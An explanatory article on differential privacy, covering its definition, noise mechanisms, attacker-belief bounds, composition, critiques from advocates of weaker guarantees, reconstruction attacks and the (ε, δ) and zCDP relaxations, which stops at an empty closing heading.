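# Differential privacy and weaker privacy guarantees for releasing data and machine-learning models

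## What does differential privacy guarantee?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on how an organisation publishes information computed from people's records. A procedure meets the condition if changing any one person's record would barely change the probability of any result. In practice, organisations meet it by adding random noise. Computer scientists formulated the condition in 2006, and it soon became the leading formal definition of data privacy. *SoK* (Desfontaines and Pejó, 2020), a survey of the field, lists the US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and Microsoft among its adopters and counts roughly 200 definitions inspired by differential privacy.

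The condition can apply to anything that someone computes from personal records. Four kinds of release matter most:

- Statistics, such as counts, averages and tables.
- Microdata: a dataset with one record per person, usually without the names and with some values altered.
- Synthetic data, meaning artificial records drawn from a model fitted to the real ones.
- Trained models, that is, machine-learning systems that learned from the records and may retain traces of them.

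Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, classify leaks by what an attacker learns. Identity disclosure means finding out which record belongs to a given person. Attribute disclosure means learning a confidential fact about them, such as their income or diagnosis. Membership disclosure means learning that they are in the data. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez consider attribute disclosure the serious one and think the other two matter mainly because they can lead to it. For example, knowing that a neighbour is in a dataset reveals their diagnosis if every patient in it has the same disease, but knowing that they are in a national census reveals nothing, because everyone is. Membership disclosure became a prominent concern only with machine learning, where inferring membership is often the only plausible attack on a model that outsiders can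 query but not inspect.

### Why removing names is not enough

Deleting names and ID numbers does little to prevent any of this. Attributes such as postcode, birth date and sex are quasi-identifiers, which are harmless individually but can identify people in combination. Together, these three single out 87% of the US population, according to a figure from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez cite. Dwork and Roth (2014), in the standard textbook *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe two well-known cases in which matching datasets identified people. Matching "anonymised" medical data against the public voter register revealed the records of the governor of Massachusetts, and matching Netflix viewing histories against the Internet Movie Database identified individual subscribers. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a second dataset.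 If an urgent care centre's records for one day contain only a handful of diagnoses, anyone who saw a neighbour go in that day can narrow the neighbour's diagnosis to those few.

Publishing only totals doesn't solve the problem either. Dwork and Roth describe a differencing attack on a medical database that is known to include a certain Mr X. The attacker asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people *not named X* have it. Both questions are about large groups, but subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether Mr X has the trait. The data holder could try to refuse suspicious pairs of questions, but a refusal can itself reveal information, and detecting every such pair can be computationally infeasible.

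Statistical offices have traditionally dealt with these risks heuristically. Staff suppress some values, release only a sample or add a little noise. They then measure on the actual output how much accuracy they lost and how likely disclosure is, and keep adjusting until the risk falls below some threshold. Formal protection starts with a stated condition and uses only methods that provably meet it. The earliest such condition was k-anonymity, from the late 1990s, which requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in the data to occur in at least k records. Unlike a test, which covers only the attacks that the tester ran, a proof can cover attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the protection it gives depends on the definition it starts from, and finding a good definition turned out to be hard.

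### The definition

No useful database can guarantee that access to it will not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed this goal in 1977, and Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that it cannot be achieved. Suppose that a woman's exact height is a secret, and that an attacker knows she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing the average height of Lithuanian women then reveals her height, even if nobody ever measured her.

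Dwork drew the conclusion that the promise has to be relative. Bad things may still happen to a person after a release, but they should be almost exactly as likely whether or not that person's record was in the data. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

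Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. The probabilities come only from M's random choices, so the inequality holds regardless of where the data came from or what the attacker knows. It must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε, called the privacy budget, sets the strength of the guarantee. One person's record can make an output at most 10.5% more likely at ε = 0.1, at most 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and at most 148 times as likely at ε = 5. At ε = 0 the output would not depend on the data at all, so it would be perfectly private but useless.

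*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, had presented the idea a few months earlier in 2006 under the name ε-indistinguishability and worked out how much noise it requires. The paper built on a 2003 result by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, who showed that an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole database if they can ask for as many counts as they like and the noise in each answer is small relative to the square root of the number of records.

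Published values of ε are not always comparable, because "differ in one record" has two definitions. It can mean that one person's record changes, as in the original paper, or that one person's record is added or removed, as in many later ones. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with ε = 1 under the add-or-remove definition may only guarantee ε = 2 under the other.

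The definition also limits a *ratio* of probabilities, where a cryptographer might have expected a limit on the difference. In the 2017 journal version of the original paper, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) explain why with a deliberately bad procedure. Imagine a data holder with a million records who publishes each one in full with a probability of one in a thousand. Any given person's participation shifts the probabilities by only 0.001, yet about a thousand people have their records exposed. The ratio catches this at once, since an output that contains Alice's record is possible if she is in the data and impossible if she isn't. No finite ε allows that. (The most widely used variant, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, readmits a very small additive amount, δ.)

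Differential privacy is a property of the procedure, as Desfontaines and Pejó stress, whereas k-anonymity is a property of the output dataset. Nobody can tell from a published figure of 1,201 alone whether it is differentially private, because it could be a noisy count or an exact one. A differentially private procedure must use randomness unless it ignores the data altogether.

Randomised response, the simplest procedure that satisfies differential privacy, is four decades older than the definition. Survey researchers have used it since 1965 to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, by the privacy researcher who blogs as Ted, describes a version with coins. Each respondent flips a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they flip again and say Yes for heads and No for tails. If the question is whether they use drugs,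 a user says Yes with probability 75% and a non-user with probability 25%. The ratio is 3, or about e^1.1, so the survey satisfies differential privacy at ε ≈ 1.1. A Yes doesn't prove that the person uses drugs, but the researcher can still estimate how many people do. If 400 of 1,000 people say Yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second coin flip, which leaves about 150 Yeses among about 500 truthful answers, or 30%.

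### How much noise it takes

Randomised response is wasteful if people are willing to trust someone with their true answers. A trusted data holder can compute the exact result and add noise once, at the end. How much noise depends on the global sensitivity of the result, written Δf: the most that changing one record can alter it, taken over all possible datasets. Global sensitivity is a fact about the question, and the data that the holder actually has play no part in it. (Local sensitivity, which starts from the actual dataset, is often far smaller, but using it naively breaks the guarantee.)

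The standard method, the Laplace mechanism, adds a random number y from the Laplace distribution, whose density is (1/2λ) × e^(−|y|/λ). This is a sharp peak at zero with tails that fall off exponentially on both sides, and its standard deviation is √2 × λ. The scale λ has to be

λ = Δf / ε.

This choice of λ guarantees ε-differential privacy because changing one record moves the true answer, and so the centre of the peak, by at most Δf. Moving the peak that far changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δf/λ), which equals e^ε when λ = Δf/ε.

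The noise scale is Δf/ε, with ε in the denominator because stronger privacy means a smaller ε and requires more noise. A widely used preprint of *Individual Differential Privacy* (Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2017) has the fraction inverted, as ε/Δf, and Dwork's 2006 paper contains the same error in a sentence just after a theorem that gives the correct relation.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes, with ε = 1. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so Δf = 1, λ = 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the true count is 1,200, the hospital might publish 1,201, and the error will exceed 3 only about 5% of the time. Errors of this size are negligible for nearly any use of a count of 1,200. The noise would be the same if the count were 12 or 1.2 million.

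A request for one named person's income, where incomes can lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000,000, needs far more noise than the patient count. Changing that person's record could move the answer across the whole range, so Δf = 1,000,000, and at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 million. The published figure would be off by more than the entire range about 37% of the time. It carries almost no information, as intended, because a useful answer would be the disclosure that differential privacy is meant to prevent. The upside-down formula would give noise of only about a millionth of a currency unit, which would reveal the true income. Nobody would notice the mistake with the patient count, because both versions of the formula give a scale of 1.

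The total income of 10,000 people has the same sensitivity as one person's income, because one record can still move it by up to 1,000,000, so it needs the same 1.4 million of noise. But the total grows with the number of people while one person's possible influence stays fixed, so the noise is a smaller share of the result. If the average income is 50,000, the total is 500 million and the noise is less than 0.3% of it. Dividing by 10,000 gives the average, with an error of about 141 on a figure of 50,000.

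If each person falls into exactly one cell of a table of counts, the table's sensitivity is 1 or 2, however many cells it has. Adding or removing a person changes one cell by 1, and changing a record changes at most two cells by 1 each. Treating a table with a thousand cells as a thousand separate questions would therefore add a thousand times too much noise. Dwork credits Nissim and Adam Smith with noticing this, and says the example was pivotal in convincing her that the approach was viable.

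Microdata, which are files of individual records, are at the other extreme. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez say that publishing such a file amounts to answering the income question for every person in it. Most of the dispute over whether differential privacy is too strict concerns such releases.

Trusting the data holder also allows more accurate results. In the coin-flip survey of 1,000 people, the estimated number of drug users has a standard deviation of about 27. If a researcher held the true answers and published the number with Laplace noise at the same ε, the standard deviation would be 1.3. The gap grows with the square root of the number of people.

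### What ε means for an attacker

A ratio of probabilities is hard to have feelings about. It translates fairly directly, though, into what an attacker can come to believe. Suppose an attacker wonders whether Alice is in a dataset, and assigns this a probability p before seeing the release. By Bayes' rule, the odds afterwards are the odds before multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities of the published output, and differential privacy caps that ratio. So, as Ted puts it in betting terms, the odds can grow by at most a factor of e^ε. In terms of probability, the attacker's belief afterwards is at most

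p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−ε)).

For an attacker who starts at even odds, the ceiling simplifies to e^ε / (1 + e^ε). In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) prove that a procedure is ε-differentially private exactly when the ceiling and the matching floor hold for every dataset, target and starting belief. They also derive the largest percentage-point rise in the attacker's belief across all starting beliefs.

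| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 10% | Largest possible rise | Standard deviation of noise in a count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 2.5 points | 14 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 24.5 points | 1.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% | 84.8 points | 0.28 |

In an example from Kazan and colleagues, employees answer Yes or No to whether they feel supported by their manager, and the manager sees noisy totals. If the manager initially thought there was a 50% chance that a certain employee would say No, then at ε = 0.1 that estimate stays between 48% and 52%, even if the manager knows how everyone else answered. At ε = 5, the manager could become almost certain of that employee's answer.

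These figures are upper limits that assume the most revealing output the procedure could produce and an attacker who knows every other record in full. A real attacker will usually learn less, sometimes much less. But at ε = 5, people are protected only by the difference between what a real attacker learns and this worst case, and the definition does not estimate that difference. This is why Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that a data holder who picks a large ε has to go back to testing the output for disclosure, which formal definitions were supposed to make unnecessary.

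### Several releases, later analysis and groups

Data holders rarely publish just one result, and the privacy guarantees of separate results combine predictably. If one result satisfies differential privacy at ε₁ and another, about the same people and with fresh noise, satisfies it at ε₂, then the two together satisfy it at ε₁ + ε₂. This property is called composition. It holds because the probability of seeing a particular pair of results is the product of their separate probabilities. One record can change those probabilities by factors of at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so it can change the product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Composition holds even when an analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer, or when the data holders are unaware of each other. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish at ε, and someone who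 attended both has a guarantee of 2ε.

Composition explains why people call ε a budget. An attacker could ask for the same count a hundred times at ε = 1 and average the answers, which would cut the error from 1.4 to 0.14. But the total ε for those answers is 100, and a data holder who tracks the total would have stopped answering long before. The differencing attack on Mr X is also unreliable. With each count noisy at ε = 1, the difference between them has noise with a standard deviation of 2, while the true difference is either 0 or 1.

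But the total budget can grow too large to protect people well. Because ε is an exponent, doubling it squares the limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez report that many practical deployments started with values of 1 or less and reached two or even three digits through repeated releases. The attributes within a record also share the budget. If a file has ten attributes per person and a total ε of 1, each attribute gets 0.1, and the noise on the income column rises from 1.4 million to 14 million. Even so, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez concede that no other formal definition handles repeated releases about the same people better. Combining two k-anonymous files can leave someone with no protection at all.

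Anything computed from a differentially private output, without going back to the original data, is differentially private at the same ε. This property is called immunity to post-processing. The hospital can round its noisy count or replace a negative one with zero without weakening the guarantee. The bound still holds if an attacker links the output to voter registers, waits twenty years for better computers, or obtains datasets that don't exist yet. For a trained model, the output is the full set of learned parameters. If the developers add the noise during training, as the standard method DP-SGD does, post-processing covers every answer the model gives. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) therefore presents the guarantee as a defence against attackers who try to work out whose data a model learned from.

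The guarantee also covers groups, but it weakens as the group grows. If it holds at ε for one person, it holds at c × ε for c people together. At ε = 1, the combined records of a family of five can make an output up to 148 times as likely, the same factor as for one person at ε = 5. Dwork considers this weakening appropriate because statistical releases are meant to disclose facts about large groups. A person's protection therefore depends on what counts as one record. If a hospital's file has a row for each visit and the guarantee covers one row, a patient with twenty visits is protected only at twenty times the stated ε. Kazan and colleagues note that real deployments often protect either one user or one user *per day*, and under the daily version a month of use at ε = 1 a day adds up to ε = 30.

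### What it does not promise

Suppose Alice smokes and her insurer knows it. A medical study then finds that smoking causes cancer, and her premiums go up. Dwork and Roth grant that the study may have harmed her and that it told the insurer more about her. But they argue that it didn't leak her information, because its conclusion would have been the same without her in it. Differential privacy doesn't protect her from this kind of inference and isn't meant to, since a definition that blocked such inferences would also block medical research.

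Differential privacy limits how much a person's own record can add to the risk they face, and the limit depends on ε. Some advertising promises more than this. NIST, the US standards institute, finalised guidelines on evaluating differential privacy guarantees in March 2025. It gives the example of a software vendor who promises that re-identifying anyone in the database will be impossible, which the definition does not guarantee.

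A pattern in a population can sometimes reveal a personal secret. Suppose a care home has 50 residents and an infection so contagious that either everyone has it or nobody does. The home publishes the number of cases at ε = 1, and the figure comes out as 49. Anyone who knows how the infection spreads can now be nearly certain that Alice has it, although the table above gives a maximum of 73% for someone who started at even odds. The table doesn't apply here because its calculation assumes an attacker who already knows the other 49 results, and that attacker could already have inferred Alice's. When people's records are independent of one another, the bounds also hold for attackers who know less, as Ted writes, but the residents' records are not independent.

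Desfontaines and Pejó describe an ongoing debate over how to interpret the definition in such cases. Under the causal reading, the guarantee held, because changing Alice's record before the count would have left the published figure about the same. The associative reading asks what the output reveals about Alice, including through anything correlated with her illness. Under that reading, the guarantee holds only if records are independent or the attacker knows every other record. The causal reading seems closer to what Dwork intended to promise in 2006, but it is probably not what most people would expect from the word "privacy". *On the Semantics of Differential Privacy and Its Responsible Use* opens with the observation that data scientists still don't broadly understand what the guarantee means when records are correlated.

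## When is that guarantee stricter than a release needs?

In *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, a short opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2021) make the best-known case against using differential privacy everywhere. They accept the definition and agree that it works in its original setting, where analysts send questions to a data holder and get noisy answers back. But they argue that companies and statistical offices then extended it to whole files of records, daily data collection from phones, and machine learning, where it usually results in poor data or poor privacy.

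Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez restated the case in 2025. They also helped invent an alternative, individual differential privacy (iDP), which compares only the actual dataset with its neighbours. Their opponents include Dwork and Daniel Kifer, a computer scientist who has worked with the US Census Bureau.

### Hiding who is in the data

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that differential privacy protects confidential facts indirectly, by hiding whether a person's record is in the data. They object that this requires disturbing nearly everything to hide a person's presence, which is often harmless to reveal or, as in a census, already public.

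In other datasets, such as a file of HIV patients, membership is the secret. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) adds the examples of a drug trial and an abortion clinic. Publishing only totals doesn't remove the risk. In 2008, geneticists showed that they could tell whether someone had taken part in a study by comparing the person's DNA with the study's published frequencies of genetic variants and with the same frequencies in the general population. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by changing who could access such statistics. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez accept that membership is sometimes secret, so the two sides mostly disagree about how often it is.

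A bigger weakness in the objection is that no longer hiding membership does little by itself to reduce the noise, most of which is there to hide what the records say. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, point out that when neighbouring datasets differ by a *changed* record, the number of people is public. For a full census, that leaves only the contents of each record to protect. The counts still need noise, because changing someone's answers can move a count by 1, and a request for one person's income still has a sensitivity of 1,000,000.

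### Common records and rare ones

A stronger objection is that differential privacy adds as much noise for people with common records as for people with rare ones. In a file of incomes, thousands of people may earn about 50,000, while only one may earn 900,000. The noise is equally large for all of them because global sensitivity depends on the most extreme record that anyone could submit.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that a small ε needlessly spoils the common records, while a large one leaves the rare records exposed. At ε = 50, which they say some applications exceed, the noise on each income has a standard deviation of about 28,000. That is more than half of the ordinary income, but the top earner still stands out. Under k-anonymity, a data holder only has to alter records whose combination of quasi-identifiers occurs fewer than k times.

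Defenders answer that unusual people most need protection, and that noise sized for typical records doesn't protect them. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, imagine computing the average wealth of a hundred Amazon employees who tested positive for COVID-19. If the average is above a billion dollars, readers can guess that Jeff Bezos tested positive. Kifer and colleagues add that people differ in what they want to hide (a healthy person may not mind revealing medical data), and that treating every fact as sensitive lets them change their minds later.

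Steinke and Ullman mention capping each value before averaging as one remedy. If a data holder caps incomes at 200,000 instead of 1,000,000, the error in the average of 10,000 incomes falls from 141 to 28, with the full guarantee intact. The holder has to choose the cap without looking at the data, and any income above it biases the average downwards, but the gain in accuracy is usually worth it. Capping does almost nothing for a file of individual records, though. At ε = 1, the noise on a single capped income would still be about 283,000, which is more than the whole range of capped incomes, so the critics are right about the loss of accuracy in microdata.

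### Datasets that do not exist

The definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including unrealistic ones. Suppose a firm wants to publish the median salary of its 1,001 employees, who all earn between 30,000 and 80,000. Changing one record might move the median by 20. In a hypothetical second firm, where 500 people earn nothing and 501 earn 1,000,000, changing one record can move the median from 1,000,000 to 0. Global sensitivity must be large enough to cover the second firm, so with the Laplace mechanism at ε = 1, the first firm would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 million to a median of about 50,000.

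Soria-Comas and colleagues proposed iDP to avoid this kind of waste. They reasoned that there's no point in hiding the difference between two datasets that have nothing to do with the real one, according to the summary in *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (Protivash, Durrell and colleagues, 2022).

But only the data holder knows which dataset is real. If the amount of noise depends on the data, the noise carries information about the data, and Protivash and colleagues reconstructed entire datasets from answers that satisfied iDP at arbitrarily small ε. Data holders can recover some of the lost accuracy while keeping full differential privacy. To do this, Kobbi Nissim and colleagues devised smooth sensitivity, an upper bound on local sensitivity that adapts to the data. So the median example is more an argument against the simplest way of adding noise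 than against the definition.

### What attackers know

Differential privacy protects Alice even from someone who knows every other record. Breutigam and Reischuk (2025), in *Statistical Privacy*, consider this scenario unrealistic in many applications and say that guarding against it reduces accuracy. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) gives the example of a referendum with ten million votes and an attacker who already knows 99% of them. If each of the 100,000 unknown votes could go either way, their total could easily vary by a few hundred. That variation hides any one person's vote, so the exact result reveals nobody's choice. Publishing it still violates differential privacy, because it contains no added noise.

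The standard reply is that nobody can list in advance what attackers will know. Steinke and Ullman, in *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (2020), describe a differencing attack in which an employer asks the firm's health insurer how many employees have a certain condition. The answer is 416. A new employee then starts, and when the employer asks again the next day, the answer is 417. Each answer alone reveals little about any one employee as long as the employer is unsure about the rest, but together they suggest that the new employee has the condition. The insurer's reasoning about what the employer didn't know fails once the two answers are combined. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calls such assumptions very brittle, since anyone's future release can invalidate them when it is too late to take the data back.

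Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia themselves credit differential privacy with making no assumptions about attackers' knowledge, but they add that records must be independent. The care home residents' records did not meet that condition.

The reply is convincing for an insurer that answers questions all year, but less so for a referendum, which happens once. However, leaving out the noise would make a referendum count almost no more accurate. At ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of 1.4 votes in a count of ten million, which matters only if the result is nearly tied. Assuming that an attacker knows little improves accuracy most for small groups, but the assumption is hardest to defend there because colleagues and relatives know a lot about each other.

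### When ε is large

The critics' case is strongest for detailed releases. In *Formal versus Empirical Approaches to Data Anonymity*, Francis (2019) ran the anonymisation tool ARX at ε = 2 on a file with 5,369 rows and 16 columns, and ARX replaced every value with an asterisk. Data holders who want usable data tend to raise ε, and developers of machine-learning models face the same choice. In a 2016 experiment cited in the *Communications of the ACM* piece, an image classifier was right 86% of the time without privacy protection, 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2.

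Francis compares a large ε to a guarantee that a car will get at least half a mile per gallon. The car will probably do far better, but the buyer learns almost nothing from the guarantee, so someone has to test the car.

Francis is the main inventor of Diffix, a system that blocks known attacks without a mathematical guarantee, and openly declares a commercial interest in it. Francis compares Diffix to AES, a widely used cipher that also lacks a complete proof but is trusted because it has survived decades of attacks. Francis admits, however, that far fewer people have studied Diffix. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) report in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* that members of their group reconstructed data from Diffix.

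Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, defends the formal approach even when ε is large, arguing that the guarantee still covers future attacks and composes. Cyffers would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims to protect privacy by other means.

Cyffers also argues that a large ε can protect people better than it seems to. Suppose a survey uses randomised response to ask people to pick one of 3,790 emoji. At ε ≈ 9.3, respondents give their true choice 75% of the time, which is how often drug users say Yes in the coin-flip survey at ε ≈ 1.1. The emoji survey has a higher ε because it has more possible answers.

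However, this comparison makes the large ε look safer than it is. If an attacker has narrowed Alice's choice down to two emoji, considers them equally likely, and sees her report one of them, the attacker can be 99.99% sure that it's the true one. In the coin-flip survey, an attacker who starts at even odds can't get beyond 75%. So the protection in the emoji survey depends on attackers not knowing much, an assumption that defenders reject elsewhere.

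Experiments on synthetic data show a similar gap between guarantee and practice. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) reports that attacks that rebuild records soon stop improving as ε rises, while membership attacks on two of the generators keep getting stronger up to ε = 1,000. The paper describes the limit on reconstruction as an experimental finding rather than a guarantee.

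That seems a fair description of whatever protection exists at very large ε. At ε = 50, one person's record can make an output up to 5 × 10²¹ times as likely, and it is of little use to know that two such releases provably have a total ε of 100. The critics are right that someone has to test these releases. But the argument from composition is good when ε is small. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 1, and no amount of testing could establish a limit like that.

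### The limit every method faces

A data holder who accepts all of these objections and abandons differential privacy still can't publish accurate answers to everything without compromising privacy. Dinur and Nissim proved this in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (2003), three years before differential privacy was defined, so their theorem doesn't depend on that definition.

Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, and an attacker knows who they are but not which of them have HIV. The clinic will say how many patients in any group have HIV, with an error of at most 2. The attacker lists each patient as positive or negative, then checks the list against all the answers. If any answer differs by more than 2 from the list's count for that group, the attacker discards the list and tries another.

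Suppose a list wrongly marks five positive patients as negative, and consider the clinic's answer about those five. The true count is 5, so the answer must be at least 3. The list has 0 positives in that group, so the attacker can keep it only if the answer is at most 2. No answer meets both conditions, so the attacker rejects the list, even though the attacker never finds out which five patients it marked wrongly.

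Any surviving list therefore misses at most four positive patients. By the same argument, it marks at most four negative patients as positive, so at least 92 of the 100 entries are correct. In general, if every answer about n people is within αn of the truth, a surviving list is wrong about at most 4αn of them. Even if answers were off by as much as 5% of n, the attacker could still recover at least 80% of the secrets.

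The argument applies however the clinic produced its answers, because the attacker only needs them to be within 2 of the truth. Staff could have added noise under iDP or some other relaxation, swapped values between records, or counted from synthetic data. A weaker definition might allow answers that accurate where differential privacy would not, but it would then allow the reconstruction too.

Asking about every possible group drawn from 100 patients would take about 10³⁰ questions, so nobody could carry out this attack. Dinur and Nissim also found a fast attack, in which the number of random questions is roughly proportional to the number of people, n. It uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find a list that matches the answers. The fast attack needs more accurate answers, with errors well below √n. For 10,000 people √n is 100, so errors of around 10 could be small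 enough for it to work.

Larger errors don't guarantee privacy, either. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a data holder who answers every question using only a random half of the records. Nobody could reconstruct the unused records from the answers, but the answers could reveal everything about the people whose records were used.

Dwork, Smith and colleagues go further, saying that differential privacy comes "at no extra cost in accuracy" because the noise it needs matches the limits that known attacks impose. Protivash and colleagues similarly argue that any method that protects confidentiality would face the same complaints about accuracy. This is a good defence for large collections of counts, but it doesn't show that every release needs as much noise as differential privacy requires, and the referendum is a counterexample.

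Relaxing the definition helps more when a data holder answers few questions. Dwork and Nissim note in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that as databases grow, it becomes realistic to ask far fewer questions than there are people, and the theorem then no longer forces the noise to be large. Steinke and Ullman give a rule of thumb for the opposite case, that an attack is probably possible if there are many more published values than people. The error needed also depends on the kind of question. A table that puts each person in exactly one cell can satisfy differential privacy with errors far below √n.

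A file of individual records is the hardest case, because anyone who has it can count any group in it. If all those counts were accurate, an attacker could use them to reconstruct the original data. Some counts from a safe file must therefore be wrong, whichever privacy definition its publisher adopts. Dwork, Smith and colleagues conclude that no noisy table can give highly accurate answers to every question analysts might later ask, so data holders have to decide which questions matter most.

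## What is gained by allowing a small chance of failure?

The most widely used relaxations of differential privacy still cover every pair of neighbouring datasets and assume nothing about what an attacker knows, but they let the ratio of probabilities exceed e^ε on rare occasions. This allows a data holder who publishes many results about the same people to add much less noise. Almost all machine learning with differential privacy relies on this reduction.

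Researchers call the original condition, which has no exceptions, pure differential privacy. Approximate or (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which also dates from 2006, adds a small constant:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) describes δ as the probability that the ε guarantee does not hold. If the ratio stays within e^ε except with probability δ, the procedure satisfies the definition. But δ doesn't limit how bad the exception can be. A data holder could publish the whole dataset with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise publish nothing, and still satisfy the definition at ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The lottery that publishes each record with that same probability, which the pure definition rules out, would also satisfy it, and among 300 million records it would expose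 about 300 people. So δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

### Why Gaussian noise fits

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, fails much less severely. With Laplace noise, the ratio between two shifted curves is capped. A bell curve's tails fall off faster and faster, so with Gaussian noise the ratio keeps growing with distance from the centre, and no finite ε covers every possible output.

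Large ratios are very rare, though. Suppose one record can change the true answer by Δ, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the ratio, called the privacy loss, then also follows a bell curve, with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and variance Δ²/σ².

Two later definitions describe this behaviour directly. Both use the Rényi divergence between the output distributions P and Q of two neighbouring datasets:

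D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

This is a kind of average of the ratio P/Q, and a larger α gives more weight to the outputs where the ratio is highest. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP (zero-concentrated differential privacy) if the divergence is at most ρα for every α above 1. It satisfies (α, ε)-Rényi differential privacy if the divergence is at most ε for one particular α. For Gaussian noise the divergence is exactly αΔ²/2σ², so ρ = Δ²/2σ².

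Neither definition allows a data holder to publish whole records by lottery, because that would make the divergence infinite.

Data holders usually convert the result back to ε and δ so that others can compare it. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, list the conversions. An (α, ε)-Rényi guarantee implies (ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-differential privacy. Replacing ε with ρα and choosing the best α shows that ρ-zCDP implies

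(ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)), δ)-differential privacy.

### A thousand counts

Suppose a health survey asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions and publishes how many people answered yes to each. One person can change every count by 1. Under pure differential privacy, those changes add up to a sensitivity of 1,000, so at ε = 1 the Laplace noise added to each count has scale 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,414.

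With Gaussian noise, the relevant sensitivity is the straight-line distance that one person can move the whole list of counts. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or √1,000 ≈ 31.6. For δ = 10⁻⁶, the calculation has two steps:

1. ln(1/δ) is 13.8, and solving ρ + 2√(13.8ρ) = 1 gives ρ ≈ 0.0175.
2. Since ρ = Δ²/2σ², the noise needs σ = 31.6/√(2 × 0.0175) ≈ 169.

If 10,000 people took the survey, the typical error falls from 14 percentage points to 1.7. The privacy loss exceeds 1 about once in 14 million releases, and rarely by more than 0.2, since it exceeds 1.2 only about once in 8 billion. The conversion slightly overestimates the noise needed, and an exact calculation for Gaussian noise lowers the standard deviation to about 134.

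Most of the reduction in noise comes from how the privacy loss is added up, not from the shape of the noise. Any ε-differentially private result also satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2, so the survey could use Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 239 and still reach ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The same release satisfies pure differential privacy at ε = 5.9, so a data holder can truthfully report either a limit of 5.9 without exceptions or a limit of 1 with a one-in-a-million allowance for failure.

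Allowing a small chance of failure doesn't help if the data holder publishes only a few numbers. A single count needs noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 under the pure definition and 5.4 using zCDP. At these settings, Gaussian noise becomes the better choice when the data holder publishes about 15 counts.

De (2011), in *Lower bounds in differential privacy*, proved that for some sets of questions no pure method can match one that allows a chance of failure δ, even if δ is negligible for the size of the dataset. De's questions are artificial, but the same style of argument works for counts. Suppose ε = 1 and 6,930 people all give identical answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions. There are 2^10,000 such datasets, one for each possible list of answers, and every count is either 0 or 6,930.

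For every pure method, there is some dataset on which it makes an error of at least 3,465 more than half of the time. If a pure method instead kept all its errors below 3,465 at least half of the time on every dataset, its output would point to the correct dataset at least half of the time. Changing 6,930 records turns any of these datasets into any other, so whichever one is real, the output would have to point to each of the others with probability at least ½ × e^(−6,930). Over all 2^10,000 datasets, those probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible. Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁶ needs a standard deviation of 535, and more often than not it keeps all 10,000 errors below 2,200.

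However, De also proved that an approximate guarantee can let an output reveal far more information about the dataset as a whole than a pure one can, even when δ is negligible.

### Which properties survive

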